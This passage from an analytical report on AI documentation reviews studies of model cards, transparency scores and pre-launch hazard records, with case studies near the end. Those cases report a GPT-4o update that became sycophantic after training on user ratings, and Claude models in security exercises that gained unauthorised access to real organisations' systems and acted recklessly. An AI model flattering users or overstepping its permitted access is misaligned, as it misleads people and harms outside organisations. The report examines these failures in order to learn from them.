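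Some companies encouraged people to write hazards down. One paid a bonus to employees who had reported a potential failure that later happened. This rewards foresight, but an employee whose warning leads to a successful repair would get nothing.

Both studies took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and far more companies now build products on somebody else's general-purpose model. Teams probably still have an incentive to launch, though they may no longer use the spreadsheets.

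### Developers who build on other people's models

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) studies people who build software on models that others have trained. It analyses interviews with 16 developers and survey responses from 86, and compares their worries with 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harms and near-harms.

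The developers did most of their work on hazards late. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described testing a model for failures, but only five described reading about a model's risks as preparation. Three described examining what a dataset contained, and three described working out who would use the software and what would be sensitive for them. One said that many people "go with Meta" and so don't need to think much about ethics. If such a team documented its model space, the record would name the supplier without giving a reason for the choice.

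Some interviewees may have taken these early steps without mentioning them. The survey can't show whether they did, because it left out practices that fewer than half of the interviewees had mentioned, including these.

Documentation was common enough to be included in the survey but ranked near the bottom. Between 24% and 34% of respondents gave it low priority, depending on the kind of failure. On a scale of 1 to 4, they rated how often they kept documentation at 2.93 on average, compared with 3.25 for ensuring the quality of their data. So most developers said they documented their work fairly regularly, but did other things more often. People may overstate how often they do things they know they should.

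The interviewees' documentation varied a great deal. Some recorded test results, known limitations and advice for users, while one used disclaimers to avoid responsibility for failures. Another had to record the choice of model, its robustness and the team's efforts to reduce risks, so that the company could audit the project. No other interviewee came closer to documenting the model space, but presumably only people inside the company will read that record.

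The comparison with real incidents is most relevant to purpose statements. About 31% of the incidents involved people using software irresponsibly or in ways its developers had not intended, including relying on it too much. Survey respondents rated this the least important of eight concerns, but the ratings were close, ranging from 4.21 to 4.56 out of 5. The database relies on news coverage, so it overrepresents failures the public can see. Still, the comparison suggests that developers pay too little attention to how people will use a product, which is the part of a purpose statement that takes the most imagination.

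Developers also rated other people's poor documentation as one of their two biggest difficulties, tied with a shortage of staff. If a supplier does not explain how it tested a model or where the data came from, the team that builds on the model can either test it themselves or leave the same gap in their own records.

### What happens to a concern after somebody notices it

Commercial pressure explains much of this, but it can't explain all of it. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. The interviewees broadly shared a commitment to ending exploitation and worked for charities, research institutes and police forces as well as companies. Their systems included a chatbot for potential victims and tools that search travel and financial records for suspicious patterns.

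Some concerns led teams to change a design. One team building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the developers weighed the photographs' usefulness against the harm they could do to workers and left them out. Another organisation assumed that an abuser might be looking over the shoulder of someone using its chatbot, so it added a quick-exit button, left out user accounts, and made the chatbot reset after two hours of inactivity. This assumption belongs in a purpose statement because a developer who knows it can work out most of those features.

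In other cases, people could describe the problem but did not solve it. One researcher used synthetic data to protect victims' identities, accepted that someone might later reverse the process, and planned to deal with that if it happened. A technology developer argued that ethical questions were the responsibility of whoever applied the technology. A third interviewee, who was developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, wanted to spend time with the people who would use it. The fellowship that funded the work did not provide the resources or contacts for this, and the prototype was never finished.

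A longer form would not have helped these people notice anything more. Requiring a name and a date next to each open problem might have helped them act, because a specific date is harder to ignore than "later", but it would not have given them money or contacts.

One investigator described using visa categories, addresses and financial records to look for trafficking. When the interviewer asked whether demographic indicators could contribute to racial profiling, the investigator had almost nothing to add. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that people easily recognise concerns that fit their institution's purpose but struggle to discuss others. A standard question about who might unfairly come under suspicion could have helped here, particularly if someone from another profession had to read the answer.

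The interviewees described their own conduct, and nobody watched them at work. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also studied design choices in general and did not compare people who used documentation templates with people who didn't. Even so, their examples suggest that failing to notice problems is not always the main obstacle.

### What developers publish with open models

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and can add a model card to each model's page. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the site as it stood in October 2022. Of its nearly 75,000 models, 32,111 had a card, and those models accounted for 90% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which standard sections the cards contained.

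| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Many of these developers were probably hobbyists or students sharing an experiment. The popular models had better cards, but even among the top 100, most cards had no section on limitations.

The sections also contained less than the table suggests. About a third of the training sections, or 24% of all cards, described the training data. Of the limitations sections, 30% discussed a problem with the data, which is only about one card in twenty. Automated searches miss some passages, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

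Some developers did not write the sections published under their names. Software that builds models apparently generated 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact, as their wording exactly matched its template. The carbon figures may be useful to readers, but an auditor who took a completed section as a sign that someone had thought about emissions would usually be wrong.

For an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a member of the team who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the models' weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with those of similar models. Good cards may therefore attract users. They can also be written after every important decision has been made, by someone who presumably had no part in designing most of the models.

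In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) searched for words connected with ethics in 2,347 documents from Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing code. Because many passages were identical or nearly identical, they kept only one document from each set of copies. They also discarded irrelevant matches, which left 265 documents to analyse.

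The sample included model cards for 1,869 of the 2,000 models most downloaded from Hugging Face in December 2023. Of these cards, 656 matched the keywords, and a manual check of 243 matches found that about 64% discussed ethics. So roughly 420 of the 1,869 cards, or 22%, discussed ethics at all.

Among the 265 documents, about half described risks in the model's behaviour and about half restricted its use. Only 28% described a concern about the data, and five (2%) discussed how the people who created or labelled the data might have shaped it. One of the five was the card for Dolly, a language model from Databricks. Its developers warned that part of the data reflected the interests of Databricks employees, who are not typical of the world's population. After reading this warning, a team can ask whether its own users resemble software company employees.

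Most warnings gave readers much less information. When developers mentioned biased output, they did not identify the bias in 38% of the mentions. The most common advice was to assess the risks of one's own application, usually with no explanation of how. Gao and colleagues observe that vague warnings work more like disclaimers. A developer can write one without having examined the model, or copy one from another card. One of the better cards instead included a table of the model's performance for different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities.

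The gap is larger if the standard is what ethicists and regulators ask for. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) lists 43 ethical requirements drawn from 26 guidelines, three documentation templates, three earlier studies of model cards and ten existing model cards. Earlier studies had praised five of the ten cards, and the other five belonged to models that were popular on Hugging Face in early 2025. The five praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements between them, and the five popular ones covered 11.

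All ten included some information about the quality of their data or results, and nearly all explained the model's intended uses. None discussed trade-offs between competing goals, such as accuracy and fairness. This is a serious omission for a record of the model space, because choosing one model over another usually involves a trade-off. If the logistics company's team published a card for its hiring tool in the same style, the card would report 90% accuracy and leave out the version without career gaps.

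Puhlfürß and colleagues also found no card that explained where, how and when the developers had obtained and processed the training data. That seems a little harsh, since Dolly's card, one of the ten, identifies who wrote some of its training data. The researchers found no request for this information in the three templates they examined, so the developers were not ignoring the question. Datasheets do include this question, but the researchers excluded dataset templates from their comparison. Ten cards are also too few to give reliable percentages, and the sample favours cards that people had read or admired.

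They suggest that developers may see a model card as a marketing tool. That would fit their ten cards, which explained intended uses more often than limitations. It would also fit the cards that Liang and colleagues counted, which covered training far more often than limitations. Lack of time would produce much the same pattern, since developers already have the training settings, but not the limitations, in a file.

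### The leading laboratories

The largest developers have the staff to document their models thoroughly, but some have chosen to tell the public less than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship general-purpose models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

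The fall from 58 overstates the change somewhat, because the researchers revised the indicators in 2025 and assessed some companies for the first time. But scores also fell at six companies that had taken part in 2024, including Amazon (by 2 points), Google (6), OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37). Some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

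Twenty of the indicators cover how a company acquired and processed its data, and properties of the data such as its size and languages. For each way of acquiring data, such as licensing it or generating it with another model, one indicator measures whether the company names its five main sources. According to the project's own web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies scored poorly on data acquisition and properties, as they had on data in 2023 and 2024. Many also failed to disclose basic information about the model.

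This matters to companies that build on these models. Suppose the logistics company wants to use a language model to read applications. If it knew the main sources of the training data, it might guess which kinds of career appear least often in that data and test those first. Without that information, it has to test broadly without knowing where to start.

The laboratories disclosed more about test results, but often not enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so customers can't be sure how much a high score means. Test results also come only after a model has been built, so the public learns most about the evidence that arrives last, when the choice of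 data is already hard to reverse.

Some companies publish these documents late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Google took so long to publish a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Google's delay meant that early users had to choose the model without the card, but it doesn't prove that the developers documented the model late, because Google may well have had a full internal record on the day of release.

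A company's score depends partly on how much effort it put into taking part. Seven of the 13 companies prepared their own transparency reports, and they scored considerably higher than the other six, for which the researchers searched for the information. The ranking is a fair measure of what the public could find out in 2025, but a poor guide to which company looked hardest for hazards, because a company could name every source of its data without ever having asked who was missing from them.

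### Cards drafted by language models

If developers leave sections blank because they are short of time, a language model could fill them in. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* presents MCGenie, a tool that drafts a model card from a model's research paper, settings and other files. The researchers tested it on 48 popular Hugging Face models with long, detailed cards. They rearranged the original cards to fit the same template as MCGenie's drafts, then compared the two.

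Two language models checked every section of each draft against the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. By this measure, 26 of the 48 drafts contained no errors. The other 22 each had one to three faulty sections out of more than thirty. Most faults were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong dataset size. About 23% were unsupported inferences, including speculation about how developers had used a dataset.

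Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but omissions are harder to fix. The checkers saw only the files that a draft cited, so they could not notice what it had left out, and a missing fact often creates the hazard.

| Section | Blank in the original cards (of 48) | Blank in MCGenie's drafts (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |
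| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Uses to avoid | 19 | 16 |
| Preparation of test data | 36 | 20 |

MCGenie did better than people at reporting routine facts found in the files, such as how the developers had prepared the test data. It did worse on caveats and recommendations, which people often write from what they know about a model. Its drafts differed most from the originals in sections that need interpretation, such as the reasons for choosing the data.

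Those sections matter most for finding hazards before launch. A drafting tool can report the reason for a decision only if someone has already written it down. Otherwise it has to leave a blank or supply a plausible one. If asked why the hiring tool uses the length of career gaps, the drafting tool might answer that this improves accuracy. It does, by 0.3 percentage points, and a busy developer would approve the answer. A developer who had to write the answer might have asked whose applications the extra accuracy came from.

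A second tool in the same study, which only rearranges existing cards, carried a similar risk. It made few mistakes, but occasionally added intended users the original developers had never mentioned. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* treats these additions as minor because they were vague and easy to correct. They could do more damage in a purpose statement, where invented users hide the fact that nobody has decided who the system is for.

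Automatic drafting can still help a team find mistakes. The paper and the settings file for OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper gave different values for the format of the audio input. MCGenie copied the value from the paper, and the checkers marked it as an error. A tool that reported such contradictions would be useful, because people are bad at spotting them. In the DocML experiment, both groups corrected fewer than half of the errors the researchers had planted.

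The software could sensibly fill in facts from the files and list the questions the files don't cover, leaving the team to answer those. Developers would then spend less time copying out training settings, though they might not spend the saved time on the harder questions. Nobody in this study tried dividing the work this way.

### Why public documents can't stand in for internal ones

The findings from the interviews and the audits are consistent. In interviews, developers say they do much of their work on hazards late and don't have enough time for it. The audits show that developers' cards cover training far more often than limitations, and that many of the published warnings are vague or copied. The agreement makes these findings somewhat more credible because the two kinds of evidence have very different weaknesses. Interviewees can forget or flatter themselves, and few people agree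 to talk. Anyone can check a published card, but it contains only what its writer chose to include.

The audits are therefore weak evidence of what teams know. A blank limitations section could mean that nobody thought about limitations. It could equally mean that the team discussed them at length and a lawyer advised against publication, or that the details are in an internal file like the one the developer in Gao and colleagues' interviews kept for the company's auditors. A completed section is also ambiguous, since a colleague or a program may have written it after the model was finished.

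The 2024 edition of the Transparency Index gives some idea of how much companies can hold back. That year, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information. Wan and colleagues report that the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some had to prepare their reports specially, so not all of this information had already been written up. But the companies must have known most of the underlying facts, such as how much computing power they had used, before anyone asked.

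A company that published its whole hazard record would risk revealing trade secrets, and a court could treat an overruled objection in it as proof that the company knew of a danger. Many teams would write less if they had to publish everything they wrote. An internal record can be franker, but outsiders have to take the company's word for what it contains.

Counting hazards in published cards would also miss the best outcome, which is a hazard removed before launch. The team that built the screening tool for workers decided not to collect photographs. A model card for the finished tool would list the data it collects, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that photographs were ever considered. The same would be true of career gaps if the logistics company drops them before launch. A team that finds a hazard early and removes it may publish a shorter list of limitations than a team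 that finds it late and writes a warning.

To tell whether writing the documentation led a team to find a hazard, a researcher would need dated drafts and a record of the decisions that followed. With these, the researcher could check whether the hazard first came up in a meeting, a test or an answer on a form, and how long the team took to act on it. Audits of finished cards can't reconstruct that order of events, and the people interviewed in these studies were recalling it from memory.

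## Known failures examined afterwards

After a serious failure, someone may reconstruct what the developers knew and when, which a finished model card doesn't show. Four such accounts cover a hospital algorithm, a model for pneumonia patients, an update to ChatGPT and a set of security tests. In each, the hazard depended on a fact that someone could have recorded beforehand, though recording it would not always have been enough.

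### A care-management algorithm that predicted costs

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health needs. Places are expensive, so they use software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial tool at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

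The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

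The cause was the algorithm's target. Its stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it predicted each patient's health care costs for the following year. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how much care Black patients needed.

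Two common checks would have reassured the developers. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But cost was itself the flawed target, so checking predictions against it could not reveal the problem, as with the managers' ratings in the hiring example.

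Everything needed to spot the problem was known before 2019. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. The use of costs was also public, since the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. A useful record would have listed the algorithm's goal next to its prediction target and included the question of who might need a lot of care but cost little. A researcher who studied access to healthcare would very probably have recognised the hazard, but an engineer or actuary might have seen only the industry's usual method.

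Who wrote the purpose statement would also have mattered. These programmes are partly meant to save money, which is why Obermeyer and colleagues call costs a reasonable choice of target. If the manufacturer had written "find the patients who will cost the most", the purpose would have matched the target. The mismatch would have appeared only when a hospital wrote down what it wanted the software for.

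A record of the model space could have shown other possible targets. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
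| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. A team could have listed these options during framing. To find out how much the choice mattered, it would have had to train the models and compare them using data on health as well as costs.

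The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of health and costs, while keeping the same inputs and training process, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. So the choice of target was still fairly easy to reverse years into the algorithm's use, although patients had already missed out on care.

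Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, but this did little to raise the share of Black patients. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have raised the figure to 26.9%. A purpose statement could truthfully have said that a doctor makes the final decision, but this would have misled readers who took it for a safeguard.

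### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as good news

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project came to reject its most accurate models.

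Those models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers also tried a less accurate system that produced rules people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment greatly reduced their risk. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied new patients with asthma the treatment that had kept earlier ones alive.

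The neural networks had almost certainly learnt the same pattern, that asthma lowered the risk. The researchers could have dealt with it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they had no way of telling what else the networks had learnt, so they chose logistic regression instead. That model had learnt the pattern too, but they could see the coefficient for asthma and change it.

Ordinary testing would have missed the hazard. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so rating them as low risk would have improved the model's score.

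The data record would have exposed the hazard only if it had included a sentence such as "patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care". Most doctors who read that beside a purpose statement about deciding whom to admit would have seen the danger. It's less clear that anyone would have written the sentence. Caruana and colleagues had data on 14,199 patients with 46 inputs, and asthma was one of the yes-or-no entries. The doctors knew how they treated asthma but might not have thought of that treatment as a fact about a dataset.

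A template could ask whether anyone treated people differently because of an input, and whether the system would change that treatment. A doctor could work through 46 inputs in an afternoon, and might well notice the problem with asthma. But when Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same data, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care, but would have had to investigate to be sure. Caruana (2017), in the lecture slides *Transparent ML*, doubts that studying the data would reveal every such problem, because he considers the data "much too difficult to fully understand". The team couldn't have collected better data either, since it would be unethical to withhold treatment from people with asthma to see how many died.

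A data record would have been more useful for simpler matters, such as explaining in one line how heart rates were coded. In the same dataset, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero. Caruana and colleagues noticed an odd-looking graph, found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, and concluded that whoever entered the data had used zero for "normal".

The team found the asthma hazard because it tried a variety of models. If it had compared candidates only by accuracy, it would have discarded the readable rules before anyone read them. The model space should therefore include at least one model that people can inspect, even if they don't expect to use it, and the record should include what they learnt from it. Such a model need not perform much worse. On the 14,199 patients, the newer readable model scored 0.857 and logistic regression scored 0.843.

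Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care, so it has no reason to remove the rule, but a hospital deciding who should get that care does.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

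On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

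OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial by themselves, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

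OpenAI staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. Before the launch, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

A record of the training objective would have listed the thumbs-up reward. Anyone who compared it with the Model Spec and asked when users might approve of a bad answer would probably have thought of flattery. A separate entry for each change would have been less useful, because the problem seems to have come from their combination. But even a good entry would mostly have repeated what OpenAI's staff had already discussed.

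Although OpenAI already had a general concern about sycophancy, none of its standard pre-launch evaluations measured it, and its hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but one of the measures in such trials was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had been trained partly to earn those ratings and could be expected to do well on them, so the trial was a poor check on whether the reward had worked as intended.

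OpenAI then had to weigh favourable results against a few testers' impressions. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even when they are hard to measure.

An up-to-date purpose statement might have given the testers' doubts more weight. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery is irritating in an answer about spreadsheets but can be dangerous when someone is asking whether to stop taking medication. A team that still imagined mostly users with spreadsheet questions would have underestimated how severe the hazard was.

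### Security tests that were connected to the internet

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers, usually in an exercise with a fictional target. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during such exercises. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. An outside company, Irregular, had built all four exercises.

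In each case, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, when in fact they did. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither realised that the connection was open until Anthropic reviewed its past tests in July, at least six months after the first incident.

The crucial assumption about the conditions of use was therefore already written down. A reviewer who read "simulation, no internet access" would probably have felt reassured and moved on. To be useful, the entry would have needed to record who had checked the connection, when and how. This is especially important when two organisations share the work, because each can assume that the other has checked. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive cited time pressure, and that models from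 OpenAI and Google also reached real systems during the company's tests.

Watching the models would have been an unreliable way to find the error. In its first review, Anthropic found that six of 141,006 runs had led to an incident, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Trying to open an outside web page before each exercise would have tested the assumption directly. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking for internet access beforehand would have helped.

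In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim gives the model a reason to believe that whatever it finds must be part of the exercise.

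The same distinction would improve a purpose statement. "Recruiters review every rejection" could describe what happens or state a rule that somebody hopes recruiters will follow. If it's a description, someone should check it, and if it's a rule, someone should be responsible for enforcing it.

### Record, test or decision

The four cases can be sorted by what would most likely have prevented the failure or, for the pneumonia model, by what did prevent it.

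| Case | What was most needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Care-management algorithm | A written record | The goal, the target and the gap in spending were all known, but to different people |
| Pneumonia model | A test | Reading a trained model revealed a pattern that a description of the data might well have left out |
| Security exercises | A test | The written assumption was false |
| GPT-4o update | Action on a known concern | Staff had discussed the risk and testers had doubts before the launch |

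Two of these judgements are debatable. A doctor might have exposed the asthma problem on paper if asked the right question, though probably not every similar pattern in the data. OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy as well as the will to delay, and such a test would have given the testers firmer evidence to weigh against the favourable results. The case still belongs in the last group because OpenAI had enough warning to run such a test, or to postpone the launch until it had one.

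Records and tests complement each other. A team can turn statements such as "no internet access" and "the model should not flatter users" into tests, as D'Amour and colleagues propose with their contracts. For the care-management algorithm, the written comparison had to come first because the developers' usual tests compared the algorithm with the wrong thing.

### Hindsight and missing cases

A hazard in a record is much easier to recognise once it is known to have caused harm. A full record of the care-management algorithm might have contained a hundred statements, many with a possible drawback. A reader in 2015 would have had to decide that the use of costs deserved more attention than the age of the data, the patients who had changed insurer or any of the others. A record could therefore have exposed the hazard, but might not have.

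The testers' doubts about GPT-4o are similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year, and it doesn't report how often testers felt that something was slightly off before a launch that went well. Ignoring their doubts was a much worse mistake if they had never raised any before than if they raised them every time, because routine doubts would have given little warning.

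Researchers could reduce the effect of hindsight by giving reviewers pre-launch records of many systems without revealing which had failed. They could then count how often reviewers identified the hazard that later caused harm, and how often reviewers flagged systems that turned out to be safe. None of the four accounts includes such a comparison.

These four failures are also unusual because someone was able to investigate them and willing to publish the results. Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, as well as data on patients' later health, and they note that outside researchers rarely get such access. The other accounts come from people or companies involved in the events. OpenAI published its fuller explanation just four days after it began withdrawing the update, and described part of it as an early assessment. A failure with a single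 clear cause is also more likely to become well known than one caused by many small decisions.

Even a careful account of a failure can change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a more thorough analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and had acted recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model had written. Anthropic still thinks isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented the incidents, so there is still good reason to check the connection. But anyone who classified the case in July would have missed the models' bias and recklessness.

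The most serious gap is that nobody has counted the hazards that teams documented and then ignored. Suppose a company records 200 hazards, fixes 150 and ignores 50, two of which later cause public scandals. An investigator who looked only at the scandals would find that the company had documented both hazards, and might conclude that documentation was useless, although it might have led to 150 repairs. At another company, the same two scandals might come from the only hazards that nobody wrote down. An outsider can't tell these situations apart without the companies' internal records.

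After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other case as serious. A company could similarly search its old launch reviews, covering systems that succeeded as well as those that failed, and count how many recorded hazards led to a design change, how many it knowingly accepted, and how many it forgot.

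## What existing templates and laws ask for

A team can choose from many existing forms to document its system before launch. Almost any of them would have led the developers of the care-management algorithm to describe its purpose. Fewer would have required them to explain why it predicted costs, and fewer still to say what else it could have predicted. The forms also differ in when a team has to answer and who reads the answers.

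### NIST's draft for public documents

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 300-1, a draft standard on documenting datasets and models. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), as the draft is titled, provides a template for each and advice on how to document them. The standard is voluntary, and the word "shall" marks only what an organisation must do to claim that a document conforms. NIST will submit the final version to the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards, and other members may change it. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans a revision, which may be the last. As of early December, there was no sign of that revision.

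The draft covers documents written for the public. Amironesei and Dunietz expect organisations to keep fuller internal records, and say their advice may not suit those records. The draft also covers only datasets and models, and by "model" they mean the architecture and parameters, not the filters that a developer ships with them. They leave whole AI systems to future work because they consider system documentation less mature. For the logistics company's hiring tool, this excludes the cut-off score, what recruiters see on screen and whether they can overrule the ranking. It would also exclude many of the hazards that analysts found with STPA. The Center for Democracy & Technology, where Winecoff and Bogen did their research, had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems when it commented on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger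 system-level guidance*.

Amironesei and Dunietz expect documentation work to expose some problems. A team gathering facts about a sensitive dataset may realise that it should do more to hide people's identities, which would be worthwhile even if the document were never published. A team writing down how its tests cover the intended uses may think of a situation it hasn't tested. The draft offers these as illustrations and cites no project in which they happened.

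They also advise teams to document continuously. During design, a team can record its planned data sources and collection methods, then revise the entry as plans change. It can save unfinished internal records at milestones and draw on them later for the public version. One or more people should coordinate the documentation, ask questions and raise concerns, but whoever did each piece of work should describe it. A team that did this would have the dated drafts a reviewer needs to work out when somebody first noticed a hazard. But an organisation can ignore the advice and still conform, because conformity depends on the finished document, even if it was written in the last week before launch.

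### What the NIST templates require

The dataset template has seven main fields and the model template has eight, but each requires only the field that identifies the dataset or model. NIST recommends a field on governance in both templates and one on composition and provenance for datasets. Everything else is optional, including the intended use. A document could therefore conform to the basic model template by giving only the model's name and version.

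Amironesei and Dunietz made the basic templates this loose to suit any organisation. They expect people to tighten them with "profiles", which adapt a template to a particular domain or level of risk. The draft includes a default profile for datasets and another for models, each with about 70 fields and subfields.

The default dataset profile requires an organisation to describe what the dataset contains and how it was built. If the dataset has a defined task, the organisation must also report how it checked that the data suit that task, including whether their distribution is adequate. This is close to comparing the data with the conditions of use, but the result depends on how the organisation defines the task. If the logistics company defined it as "choosing people to interview, including people returning to work", it would have to consider whether 1% of the records is enough for returners.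 If it wrote "predicting managers' ratings", the same data would look adequate.

The default model profile requires less. NIST recommends that organisations fill in the fields on intended use, design, training and evaluation, but a document can conform without any of them. The training objective and a description of the people the model could affect are both optional.

Both profiles have a field for analyses of risks and impacts. For a dataset, the field is compulsory if someone has publicly documented negative impacts and traced them to that dataset or a similar one. For a model, it is recommended under the same condition. Otherwise it's optional. In 2015, the developers of the care-management algorithm could probably have left it blank, because Obermeyer and colleagues didn't publish their findings until 2019. Developers of similar algorithms should now fill it in. The condition encourages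 teams to learn from other people's failures and saves them from speculating about every conceivable harm. But it also means NIST expects the least analysis of hazards nobody has come across yet, which teams most need help finding.

Amironesei and Dunietz point out that a team can also describe risks in most of the other fields, and may organise the whole document around risks. But neither profile has a field for the models the developers rejected. The closest is the design field, where developers may mention the objectives or observations behind a decision. The logistics company could use it to explain why it kept career gaps as an input, or it could leave the subject out.

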